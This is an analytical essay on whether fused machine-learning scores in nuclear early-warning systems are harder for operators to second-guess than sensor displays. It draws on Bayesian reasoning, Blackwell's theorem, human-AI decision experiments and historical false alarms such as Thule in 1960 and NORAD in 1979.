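# Are Opaque Machine-Learning Assessments Harder to Second-Guess than Sensor Displays?

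## How warning data reach an operator

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects missile launches and reports whether a country may be under nuclear attack. The United States and the Soviet Union built large systems during the Cold War, and China has since built early-warning radars and infrared satellites. Such systems have produced false alarms for decades, and more than once the people on duty had only minutes to judge whether a warning made sense. In the best-known case, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite alarm as false.

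One explanation for such successes is that radar and satellite displays let operators judge whether an alarm looked like a real attack. A machine-learning system may instead show a single score with no visible reason for it, and people may find that harder to question than a sensor track. No published study appears to have compared the two in nuclear warning, so the evidence must come from probability theory, past false alarms, accidents in air defence, laboratory experiments, surveys and field studies of experts.

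Second-guessing a warning means checking it against other evidence, then rejecting it if it is wrong and accepting it if it is right. An officer who dismissed every alarm would never act on a false one but would also miss the real ones. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine so much that they follow its wrong advice or miss what it failed to flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgment. Someone who accepts good advice and rejects bad advice shows appropriate reliance.

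### From launch to report

The American system is the best documented, and Sankaran (2019) outlines it in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within seconds of launch and follow the missile while the engines burn. Once it comes over the horizon, radars track it independently. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace command, assesses both sets of data in light of current intelligence and passes its assessment up the chain. A missile may take 8 to 35 minutes to arrive. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, the warning may be as short as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only a few minutes for missiles launched from submarines.

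In September 2026, the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a series that dated from 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), would probably give the first sign of an attack today. Large ground radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Greenland and Britain cover the likely approaches.

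US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear forces, has released a 2011 instruction on missile warning that clarifies what happens between the sensor and the commander. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, reproduces its definitions. Detection means picking out a launch from known satellites and from noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means processing the data, including direction and location, to separate launches that threaten US interests from those that do not. Notification means sending the result to command centres by computer link or by voice.

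In rough outline, a sensor registers heat or a radar echo, and software compares the signal with a preset threshold. Other software links successive detections into a track, then calculates the trajectory, likely impact area and time left. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, add that analytical tools compare the track with intelligence databases to judge whether the alert is genuine, while human analysts verify the output. Operators can also contact others by telephone. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described how NORAD's command director in the mid-1980s contacted sensor sites around the world as soon as launch data arrived, while the Pentagon opened a conference call with the other command posts. If the warning still seems genuine, further conferences bring in more senior people, and eventually the president.

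Every threshold in this chain is a compromise, because a setting low enough to catch faint launches also lets in more glare. STRATCOM acknowledged in the 2011 instruction that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". Under the same instruction, commanders facing short-range missiles in a regional conflict accept more false reports in exchange for speed, whereas strategic warning, which could lead to nuclear retaliation, has "little room for error".

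The main protection against error is independent confirmation, officially called "dual phenomenology", which means that sensors working on different physical principles should agree before anyone believes a warning. Glare can cause a false detection by an infrared satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo along a missile's path. Published accounts disagree about where in the chain the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes the rule as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. Hays thinks that SBIRS data alone might be enough to wake the president. Most likely, one sensor can start an alarm and the second determines how far it goes, which would fit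 the 1985 practice of opening the conference at once.

### Computers between the sensor and the screen

This kind of filtering dates back at least to the 1950s, when the United States began building SAGE, a network of computers at 24 command centres that sorted data from many radars to find Soviet bombers. By 1981 missile-warning data at NORAD went through a computer system called 427M. Its failures prompted a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, titled *NORAD's Missile Warning System*. The 2011 instruction describes processors that collect event messages from the sensors, delete duplicates and distribute "correlated data".

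Sensor displays differ in how much processing separates them from the raw measurements. The least processed show raw returns, such as blips on a radar scope or hot pixels in an infrared image. A track already contains a judgment, because software has grouped certain detections together as one object and left others out. A predicted impact area is further still from the measurements, since it depends on a model of how missiles fly. A senior commander may see only the most processed form, a map and a summary. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

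Displays along most of this range show physical quantities, such as position, speed, heat and time. An operator can compare these with what a missile ought to do, or with what another sensor shows. That is still the operator's job. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current early-warning systems as semi-automated and dependent on people to interpret incoming data. A fused score is one number or label that a system computes from several sensors or sources. It does not give the operator physical quantities to compare unless the display shows them separately.

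### Coded rules and learned classifiers

An engineer can write coded rules to separate missiles from sun glints. For example, the software might raise an alert if the heat signal exceeds a set level, lasts for a set number of frames and moves at a speed a rocket could reach. Anyone with access to the code and the data can check which conditions an event met.

To build a learned classifier, the engineer collects past events instead and labels each one real (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). A list of features *x*, such as speed, altitude and brightness, describes each event. A formula with adjustable numbers, the parameters *θ*, turns the features into a score between 0 and 1:

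*s* = *f*(*x*; *θ*)

Training is a search for parameters that bring the scores close to the labels. A common method is to minimise the sum, over all the examples, of

−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

This penalty is small when a real event scores near 1 and grows without limit as its score approaches 0. The reverse is true for false events. Once training ends, the software applies the finished formula to new events. It still raises an alert when *s* passes a threshold, but nobody wrote down the boundary between real and false events.

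How easily an engineer can explain a score depends on the formula that produced it. In logistic regression, one of the simplest, each feature has a single weight, so an engineer can see that high speed raised a score and low altitude lowered it. A neural network passes the features through many layers of weighted sums, often with millions of parameters, and the effect of speed on the score can depend on the values of all the other features. An engineer cannot find the reason for a given output by reading the network's code.

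A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the event is real only if the developers have calibrated it, that is, checked that about 95 in 100 events with that score turn out to be real, and only if new events resemble the old ones. Past data contain test firings, space launches and missiles from regional wars, but no nuclear attack on the United States. A classifier can learn from them to tell a missile from a glint, but Agahi argues that telling an attack from a test takes an understanding of the political and military context that AI systems may lack. An operator may have outside knowledge that the system did not receive, for example that a test is in progress or that the two governments are on good terms.

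### Why an output may come without reasons

Opacity is the user's inability to see why a system gave its output. Discussions of AI usually attribute it to the complexity of the model, which is a real cause. Even the people who built a large neural network, and can inspect every parameter, normally cannot give a short reason for one of its scores. Explanation tools are meant to address this by adding to the output some account of what produced it.

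Secrecy can also make a warning system opaque, because an operator can't examine even a simple rule without permission to read it. Governments have reasons to keep these rules secret, since an enemy who knew the thresholds could try to stay below them, and contractors may want to protect their designs. Hays notes that the Pentagon directives on certifying nuclear command systems are themselves classified.

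A display designer may also leave the reasons for a warning off the screen to save the operator time, even when the system has them and nothing forbids showing them. A screen can show only "launch detected" for a simple threshold rule, yet show a neural network's score beside the track, the heat curve and a list of the sensors that contributed. Older systems can therefore be opaque in this way too, and redesigning the screen may be enough to fix this.

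A comparison between a radar picture and an "AI score" usually changes both the model and the display. If people do worse with the score, the cause may be the missing track rather than the neural network.

Fusion makes the display problem worse because it can hide whether independent confirmation has taken place. A fused score of 0.9 could come from a satellite and a radar that both indicate a launch, or from a satellite that indicates one very strongly while the radar shows nothing. Only the first case meets the confirmation rule. Richter and Tom raise this concern about Chinese military research, which often uses machine learning to combine a target's characteristics from several sensors into one verdict. They think China likely lacks a confirmation rule, but too little is public for them to conclude this with high confidence. They would see separate assessments for each type of sensor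 as a sign that such a rule exists.

### What is public about machine learning in missile warning

The clearest public example is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, software that Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, developed for SBIRS to handle the volume of potential missile events. The Space Force's procurement command put that volume at more than 6,500 a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). These false alarms are spurious tracks in the sensor data, and hardly any would ever reach a commander as a warning of attack. The algorithms classify each track as real or false using dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, they cut the false ones by 80% and discarded no real event.

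An 80% cut would still leave about 240 false tracks for each real one. The perfect record on real events is harder to judge, because Sodders does not say how many real tracks the trial included. If the proportion matched the daily stream, there were only about 83, and missing none of 83 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate as high as 3.5%. The developers may well have used a higher proportion of real tracks.

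What happens to a track that the software rates as false matters more for second-guessing, and public descriptions of this differ. Sodders describes the aim as showing operators fewer false events, and quotes Anita McCorvey, whose team proposed the project, on wanting to minimise what an operator has to read and evaluate. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would still present a doubtful track to the operator, who would make the decision. The operator has nothing to question if the software removes the track, but if it only marks the track as doubtful, the operator has both the measurements and the software's rating of them, which is arguably better than either alone.

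The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by March 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, likewise reported that operational use would start that year. There seems to be no public confirmation of either. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes the project as it stood in 2024.

A newer ground system called FORGE may already contain learned components. A Space Force warning squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software in September 2025, and the manufacturer, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack". That phrase could cover anything from image clean-up to the classification of launches. When Space Operations Command announced the same delivery, it wrote about speed, accuracy and cyber defence but did not mention AI. FORGE had also not fully replaced the older SBIRS ground system for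 strategic (nuclear) warning. According to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025), it will do so only once its command-and-control part is in place, which officials expected in 2028.

Little public information exists about the use of learned classifiers in operational nuclear warning, in the United States or elsewhere. General Anthony Cotton, as commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions and would keep a human "in the loop", but that statement does not show what the human sees.

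The Pentagon has begun to ask for AI systems that explain their outputs. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited companies to propose a system that would combine satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires outputs to have "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". Companies must also document their algorithms, models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. The call does not mention nuclear warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, links the project to missile defence, where crews must allocate scarce interceptors quickly.

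On paper, these requirements address all three causes of opacity. The requirement for reasoning addresses the model's complexity, documentation addresses secrecy (though only towards government evaluators), and provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from, addresses the display. DIU requires data to be displayed within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two, but it sets no numerical requirement for transparency and no test of whether an operator can use the reasoning in the time available. It also wants the alerts to support fully automated workflows, in which no operator would read the reasoning.

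An operator who doubts a score would naturally check the latest intelligence reports to judge whether an attack is plausible. If the system has already used those reports to compute the score, their agreement with it confirms very little. The operator needs the provenance record to find out whether the system used them.

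## The argument for sensor displays, and what probability theory makes of it

Several writers on nuclear policy expect people to find the output of a learned model harder to question than a conventional warning. None of them sets out the whole argument, but their points fit together like this:

1. A sensor display gives an operator cues, such as the number of missiles or a missing radar echo, to compare with physics and with the political situation.
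2. A fused score from a learned model removes those cues.
3. An explanation of the score cannot restore them in the few minutes available.
4. People tend to accept a computer's warning when they have nothing to compare it with.
5. Wrong warnings will therefore go unchallenged more often if they arrive as scores.

Petrov's 1983 false alarm is the usual evidence that such cues matter. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, write that he suspected a malfunction because the satellite system reported so few missiles and the early-warning radars had not detected them. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that he knew the system was new and relatively untested. An article from the Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Center likewise credits his knowledge of how the satellites worked and how they could fail. Only one of these cues, the number of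 missiles, came from the satellite warning. A fused score would have removed that number and might have hidden the lack of radar confirmation, but Petrov would still have known that the system was new.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, goes furthest of these writers. Lin imagines a fully automated chain from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to a national leader. A human still decides, but has "no information on which to base a decision" beyond what the AI supplies. Lin believes that in 1979 an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken a training tape for an attack. Lin's scenario is extreme because nobody between the sensors and the leader has looked at a track, whereas human analysts still check the data in the American system.

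Depp and Scharre are more cautious. They ask whether operators need the raw data or only the algorithm's conclusion, and leave the question for the Pentagon to answer. In their example, an algorithm trained to spot a missile being fuelled could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". An analyst who reads "fueling" might look for more information, while "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion, and perhaps a wrong one. The example complicates the contrast between displays and scores, because even a one-line output from an opaque model can leave the analyst something to check. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in an update, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They still see much work to do on the American commitment to human control.

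*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), a paper from the peace research institute SIPRI on military AI outside nuclear weapon systems, gives another version of the argument. It connects opacity with automation bias. As systems become more opaque, operators find it harder to interpret or challenge their outputs. But the paper adds that even people who fully understand a system may be unable to check its output, because the data are too complex or time is too short. This weakens the contrast with sensor displays, since an operator who has no time to examine a track can't question it any better than a score.

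Messmer also names both obstacles, too little time and too little information, and contrasts neural networks with rule-based systems, whose decisions are consistent and repeatable. Consistency probably doesn't distinguish the two, since a trained classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same score for the same input. The more important difference is that people can read a rule, although whether a warning officer could do so during an alarm depends on the display.

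### Objections

One reply is that a good classifier leaves people with fewer false alarms to question. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that tired, angry or poorly trained people make mistakes too, and that an effective algorithm could recognise a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. Messmer also sees this advantage, and Lin thinks AI could resolve conflicting signals faster.

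Suppose operators with a conventional display wrongly accept 1% of false alarms, or 10 in every 1,000. If a classifier removed 80% of the false alarms, as Northrop Grumman's software did with false tracks in its trial, the operators could wrongly accept 5% of the remaining 200 and still make only 10 errors. They could therefore become five times worse at second-guessing before the classifier led to more errors of this kind. This calculation probably overstates the classifier's benefit, because the false alarms it fails to remove are likely to be the ones that look most like attacks, and operators who see few false alarms get little practice at recognising them. It also leaves out any real attacks that the classifier discards.

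Horowitz does not claim that classifiers will be this good, and thinks there is too little evidence to judge how AI affects nuclear stability. Overconfidence in an algorithm could make a future officer in Petrov's position less likely to suspect an error. Horowitz expects such overconfidence mostly in the early years of a technology, when people believe it works better than it does. Later, people may trust the technology less than it deserves. If so, the tendency to accept a computer's warning changes as the technology matures, and the argument for displays could hold for a new classifier but not for a mature one.

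People also misjudge what sensor displays show. *Bolt Out of the Blue* (Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, War on the Rocks, 2018) recounts how two American privates saw a large group of aircraft on their radar, 137 miles away, on the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor. One of them tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the contact to headquarters, where someone dismissed it as a flight of friendly B-17 bombers. The display showed raw sensor data, and the radar crew read it correctly. The error came from outside knowledge, which is supposed to protect against false alarms.

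Nuño and Standley worry that an enemy could exploit an officer's "predilection to seek harmless explanations", for example by passing off a high-altitude nuclear explosion as a meteorite. An enemy could also deliberately cause false alarms until operators became reluctant to declare an emergency. Petrov's reasoning about numbers could be exploited too. A raid of five missiles looks implausible because an attacker would expect massive retaliation, but an enemy that learned that warning officers dismiss small raids would have a reason to start with one. A cue that helps officers recognize false alarms caused by glare or broken computers may therefore fail against an enemy who adapts to it.

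Nuño and Standley make a related point about independent confirmation. They discuss sensors that detect nuclear explosions, but the arithmetic is general. If each of two independent sensors detects 90% of attacks, a system that requires both to agree detects only 81%, while one that accepts a report from either detects 99%. If each sensor raises a false alarm on 1% of occasions, both do so together only 0.01% of the time, but at least one does so almost 2% of the time. Every rule that makes it easier to reject a false warning also makes the system miss more real attacks.

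Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, dispute the claim that an opaque system's errors will go unchallenged. In their example, such a system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A security officer looks at the video, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy, without learning why the system made the mistake. They are right that an operator need not understand a model to catch its errors. But the officer can do so only because there is video to check, and the nearest equivalent in missile warning is the sensor display. The example therefore supports showing the measurements beside the score. Wood and Rebera also observe that opacity depends on the user as well as the machine. This applies to displays too, since a raw radar picture means little to someone who has never learned to read one.

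### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory cannot predict how people will react to a score, but it can determine whether the score has lost anything that a perfect reasoner would want. The basic tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a belief. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies it to the American warning system, whose sensors can miss a real signal or raise a false alert. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If *E* is the evidence, then

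P(attack | *E*) / P(no attack | *E*) = [P(attack) / P(no attack)] × [P(*E* | attack) / P(*E* | no attack)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of an attack given the evidence. The first bracket holds the prior odds, the odds before the evidence came in. The second holds the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is none. For example, if a satellite gives a certain signal in 99% of attacks and on 0.01% of occasions without one, the signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of an attack, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

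When two sensors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independence here means that, once we know whether there is an attack, one sensor's reading does not help predict the other's. A radar that would miss 2% of attacks, and almost never reports anything in peacetime, has a likelihood ratio of about 0.02 when it is silent. Multiplying this by the satellite signal's ratio of 9,900 gives a combined ratio of about 198.

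If the prior odds of an attack at this moment are 1 to 100,000, a combined ratio of 198 raises them to 198 to 100,000, or about 1 to 505, a probability of 0.2%. The satellite alone would have raised the probability to about 9%. Even then, an attack would have been unlikely, because attacks are so rare that most strong signals are better explained as false alarms.

A classifier's score may hide this, because it usually includes prior odds from the training examples. If developers trained a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and false alarms, a likelihood ratio of 198 would produce a score of 198/199, or 0.995. An operator might well read that as a 99.5% chance of attack when the real chance was 0.2%. Using the score properly requires knowing the mix of attacks and false alarms in the training examples. The example below avoids this problem by using the likelihood ratio itself as the score.

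### What a summary can lose

Let *X* stand for everything the sensors have recorded and *S* = *f*(*X*) for the score. The software computes *S* from *X* alone, so the score cannot contain any information about an attack that was not in the data. The data-processing inequality expresses this as

*I*(attack; *S*) ≤ *I*(attack; *X*)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

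*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition (2019)* pairs this inequality with a theorem about decisions that the American mathematician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Blackwell compared sources of information by what a person could achieve with them. Let *u*(*a*, *ω*) be the payoff from taking action *a* when the true state is *ω* (attack or no attack). The value of the data to an ideal decision-maker, who always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, is

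*V*(*X*) = E[ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *ω*) | *X*] ]

If *S* is a summary of *X*, or a copy of *X* with noise added, then *V*(*S*) ≤ *V*(*X*) whatever the payoffs are. Someone who has the data can always compute the summary and do what they would have done with the summary alone, so the data can never leave them worse off. The converse also holds. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures (2024)* states that one source is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense if and only if its expected payoff is at least as high in every decision problem.

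The amount of information does not by itself determine its value. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order (2017)* stresses that the value depends on how much of the surviving information is relevant to the decision at hand. A score could preserve nearly everything the sensors recorded about the size of a possible attack and still omit the one detail, such as the launch site, that would show that it was a scheduled test.

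The sensor display loses this advantage if the model is right, in the sense that *S* is the true probability of an attack given all the data. Any two sets of data with the same score then make an attack equally probable, and an ideal decision-maker who knows nothing else would treat them alike. Looking at the tracks would not improve the decision, so *V*(*S*) equals *V*(*X*).

Being right in this sense is more demanding than being calibrated. A program that gave every event the same score, equal to the overall share of events that are real, would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell real events from false alarms. The requirement is also hard to check for nuclear attack because, as Horowitz notes, developers would have to train such a classifier on simulated data. A warning officer most needs help with failures that the simulation's designers did not think of, and the simulated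 data would not include those.

Operators also know things that the system does not, and whether they need the sensor display to use that knowledge depends on what it is about. Suppose a political crisis leads an operator to put the prior odds of an attack at 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 100,000. The operator can multiply the new odds by 198 and get a probability of attack of about 17%, without seeing a track. If the crisis makes an attack more likely but does not affect how the sensors behave, the operator needs only the score from them.

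Knowing that a satellite is pointing into the sun, or that another country is testing a missile today, is different because it changes how likely the satellite's signal is when there is no attack. To use either fact, the operator has to know what part of the score came from that satellite, or where the launch took place. Most stories of successful second-guessing involve this kind of knowledge.

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the decision-maker can use any decision rule. According to *Beyond Blackwell (2026)*, the ranking of information sources can change when some rules are unavailable. Its example is fairness constraints on decisions, but a warning officer is constrained too. Nobody can weigh dozens of features of a track by hand in two minutes, so the officer cannot use the rule "compute the score from the data yourself". For a real person, a good score may therefore be more useful than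 the data it came from. The theorem supports giving an ideal operator the data as well as the score, but it does not show that a person with only the display would do better than one with only the score.

### Two alarms with the same score

A fused score of 198 can arise in many ways. In one alarm, the satellite gives the very strong signal described above, with a ratio of 9,900, and the radar detects nothing, which has a ratio of 0.02. In another, the satellite gives a much weaker signal, with a ratio of 19.8, and the radar picks up a possible echo, with a ratio of 10. Multiplying the two ratios gives 198 in both cases. With prior odds of 1 to 100,000, the probability of an attack is about 0.2% either way, so if the likelihood ratios are right, the two alarms deserve the same response.

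Now suppose the operator learns that glare has blinded the satellite, so that its signal would look the same with or without an attack. The satellite's ratio becomes 1, which leaves only the radar's. That ratio is 0.02 in the alarm with no echo, so the odds of an attack fall to 1 to 5 million. In the alarm with an echo it is 10, and the odds are 1 to 10,000. The odds of an attack are now 500 times higher in one alarm than in the other, but the operator can't tell from the score which alarm is on the screen.

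The operator does not have to be sure about the glare. Suppose there is only a 1% chance of a fault that makes the satellite report its signal whether or not there is an attack. The very strong signal still appears in about 99% of attacks, but it now appears on about 1.01% of occasions without one instead of 0.01%, so its ratio falls from 9,900 to 98. The weak signal already appeared on 5% of occasions without an attack, so the fault matters much less, and its ratio falls only from 19.8 to 16.6. Multiplying by the radar's ratios gives scores of about 2 for the very strong signal and 166 for the weak one.

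| | Alarm with no radar echo | Alarm with a radar echo |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite's likelihood ratio | 9,900 | 19.8 |
| Radar's likelihood ratio | 0.02 | 10 |
| Fused score | 198 | 198 |
| Odds of attack | 1 to 505 | 1 to 505 |
| Odds with a 1% chance of a satellite fault | 1 to 51,000 | 1 to 600 |
| Odds if the satellite is worthless | 1 to 5 million | 1 to 10,000 |

A small doubt about a sensor therefore has a large effect on a score when that sensor accounts for nearly all of it. This is a probabilistic case for independent confirmation and a reason to distrust very large likelihood ratios, since a ratio of 9,900 implies that someone has ruled out nearly every way the satellite could be wrong.

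In this example, the operator could avoid the problem without seeing the infrared image or the radar picture. The two likelihood ratios, shown side by side, would be enough, even if they came from two neural networks that nobody can interpret. The screen has to separate the evidence the operator doubts from the rest. If the operator doubts one corner of the satellite's image, a separate figure for each sensor won't help, and the operator needs to see the image. When a display shows raw measurements, its designers do not have to guess in advance what people will doubt.

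A score can also hide timing. Radar silence is strong evidence against an attack only once the missile should have come over the horizon. Before then, the radar would be silent whether or not there was an attack, so the silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. An operator who sees the predicted track and the time can tell whether the silence is evidence yet. A well-designed fusion system would also account for timing, but the operator cannot tell from the score whether it has.

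All of this assumes that the sensors are independent. A bibliography from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) summarises a 1987 study by Carter, who thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would give false information at the same time unless they shared a failure mode. Two sensors share a failure mode if their data pass through the same faulty computer. Once the satellite alarm has appeared on that computer, the radar alarm adds little, and multiplying their ratios greatly exaggerates the evidence. Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of a "dual algorithm" rule, under which two AI systems with different training data and different algorithms would both have to report an attack. That might protect against a flaw in one model, but if both models used the same satellite, glare could cause both to report an attack falsely.

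### Counting the radar twice

An operator who second-guesses a score by looking at the radar screen may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the score is 198 and already takes into account that the radar is silent. The operator reasons that silence is strong evidence against an attack and multiplies the score by 0.02, which gives about 4. The odds of an attack, which were 1 to 505, fall to about 1 to 25,000. The operator now thinks an attack is 50 times less likely than the evidence warrants.

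The same mistake can make an alarm look more serious. In the alarm with a radar echo, the operator would multiply 198 by 10 and get odds of about 1 to 50, which is ten times too high. The mistake can also spread among people on a conference call. Three officers who have looked at the same score have only one piece of evidence between them, even if each finds the others' agreement reassuring.

An operator who is too careful can make the opposite error. If the score comes from the satellite alone, it is 9,900, and the radar's silence is new evidence that should lower the odds from about 1:10 to 1:505. An operator who assumes the score already includes the radar will ignore the silence and overestimate the danger by a factor of about 50. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether it includes the radar, so the operator needs the provenance record even when the model is perfect. Researchers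 have measured double counting in practice among radiologists who use AI.

An operator who sees a satellite track and a separate radar track knows that each should count once. Double counting is still possible, because a track may combine data from several sensors.

### How much a person could add to a score

Blackwell's theorem says that extra information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker, but not how much it would help. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, have developed a way to measure this. Let *R*(*D*) be the highest expected payoff that an ideal decision-maker could reach by knowing only the decisions *D* of some agent, which may be a person or a model. The added value of further information *V* is then

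*R*(*D*, *V*) − *R*(*D*)

If *D* is a model's score and *V* is a human expert's judgment, the difference is the most the expert could add to the score. It is zero if the expert's judgment is irrelevant or if the score already reflects it.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays. They compared radiologists' reports with five image models' predictions of heart trouble, using blood tests to establish the correct answers. The reports and each model's predictions both contained useful information that the other lacked. So a human reader can add information to a learned score, at least in medicine. It is unknown whether warning officers can do the same, and the method needs many cases with known outcomes, which nuclear warning does not have for real attacks.

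In a second example, on detecting fake videos, people fell well short of this ideal. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total information value available, and people's unaided judgments carried about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions before giving a final answer, their answers carried only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone. This is some evidence against the assumption that people defer to opaque outputs, although many people trust their own eyes when judging videos.

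The distinction between possible and actual benefit matters for explanation tools too. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes three measures of an explanation's value: the most benefit anyone could get from it, the part of that benefit that human judgment doesn't already supply, and the change it actually makes to people's decisions. An explanation computed from the data and the model adds nothing for an ideal operator who already has both, but the explanation "satellite 9,900, radar 0.02" could be very useful to an operator who has only the score of 198. The claim that explanations cannot restore the missing cues is therefore too strong in theory, though it may still be true of the explanations that existing tools produce, or in the time operators have to read them.

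In an experiment on house prices, Guo, Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary explanation with one based on their measure. The 421 participants estimated prices alone, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI prediction. One of the two AI models used some features that participants could not interpret, so its predictions could add more to what they already knew. With that model, the prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP, a common tool that shows how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction, made no clear difference (5.88 points). When the screen also highlighted the features for which the model's predictions contained information that people tended to miss, the reduction was 6.94 points. The gain is modest, and the experimenters had built the gap in people's knowledge into the task.

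In a later experiment, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) told people what a recommendation had left out. For *ComplLLM*, they trained a language model to read a text, compare it with an existing recommendation and name the relevant points that the recommendation did not reflect. They then asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and a recommendation based on one demographic group's ratings, and the correct answer was the majority view of a wider population. With no further help, people were right 49.8% of the time. Seeing the bare prediction of a stronger model did not help (48.2%), although that prediction contained more useful information than any other aid in the study. When people saw the missing points in words, they were right 60.9% of the time.

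An ideal decision-maker would have gained nothing from those points, because they all came from a conversation that was already on the screen. Real people gained about 11 percentage points, a kind of difference that Blackwell's theorem cannot capture. The participants were online volunteers judging a matter of opinion, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about a warning centre. Still, the design suggests a simple addition to a fused score. A line such as "radar silent, not included in score" would show the operator what to check and whether to count it.

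## False alarms in nuclear warning systems, 1960 to 1995

The claim that warning displays leave room for doubt rests largely on five false alarms: at Thule in Greenland in 1960, at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, in the Soviet Union in 1983 and in Russia in 1995. In four of the five, the screen showed a number or verdict from a computer that was not based on any measurement of a missile. People rejected it because they could compare it with other information. Declassified documents cover the two NORAD alarms in detail. Most of what is known about the other three comes from participants' memories, often recorded years later.

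### The moon over Thule

In October 1960 a new missile-warning radar at Thule picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported an attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a declassified history of American warning systems, adds only that people quickly understood that the report was false. A radar echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return. If the radar sends more pulses in that time, its computer can match the echo to a later pulse and place the moon a few thousand kilometres away, where a missile might be.

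Eric Schlosser gives a fuller account in *Command and Control*, a 2013 history of American nuclear weapons. The threat level on a display at NORAD headquarters climbed to 5, meaning a 99.9% certainty of attack. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York at a United Nations meeting, and Moscow was unlikely to attack while he was there. The account depends on the memories of people who were in the building, so the figures may be inexact.

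If this account is right, the earliest of these alarms already reached the officers as something like an AI score, though it came from a single radar site. Slemon could doubt it without seeing the radar picture, because Khrushchev's whereabouts affected only how likely an attack seemed apart from the alarm.

### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and three other American command centres showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The best account is a memo that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent to President Carter within two weeks, now declassified with its covering notes as *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). A test scenario had entered the computer system behind NORAD's warning display, and the staff could not immediately tell that it was false. According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that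 Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles, so looking for an implausible pattern would not have helped the staff detect the error.

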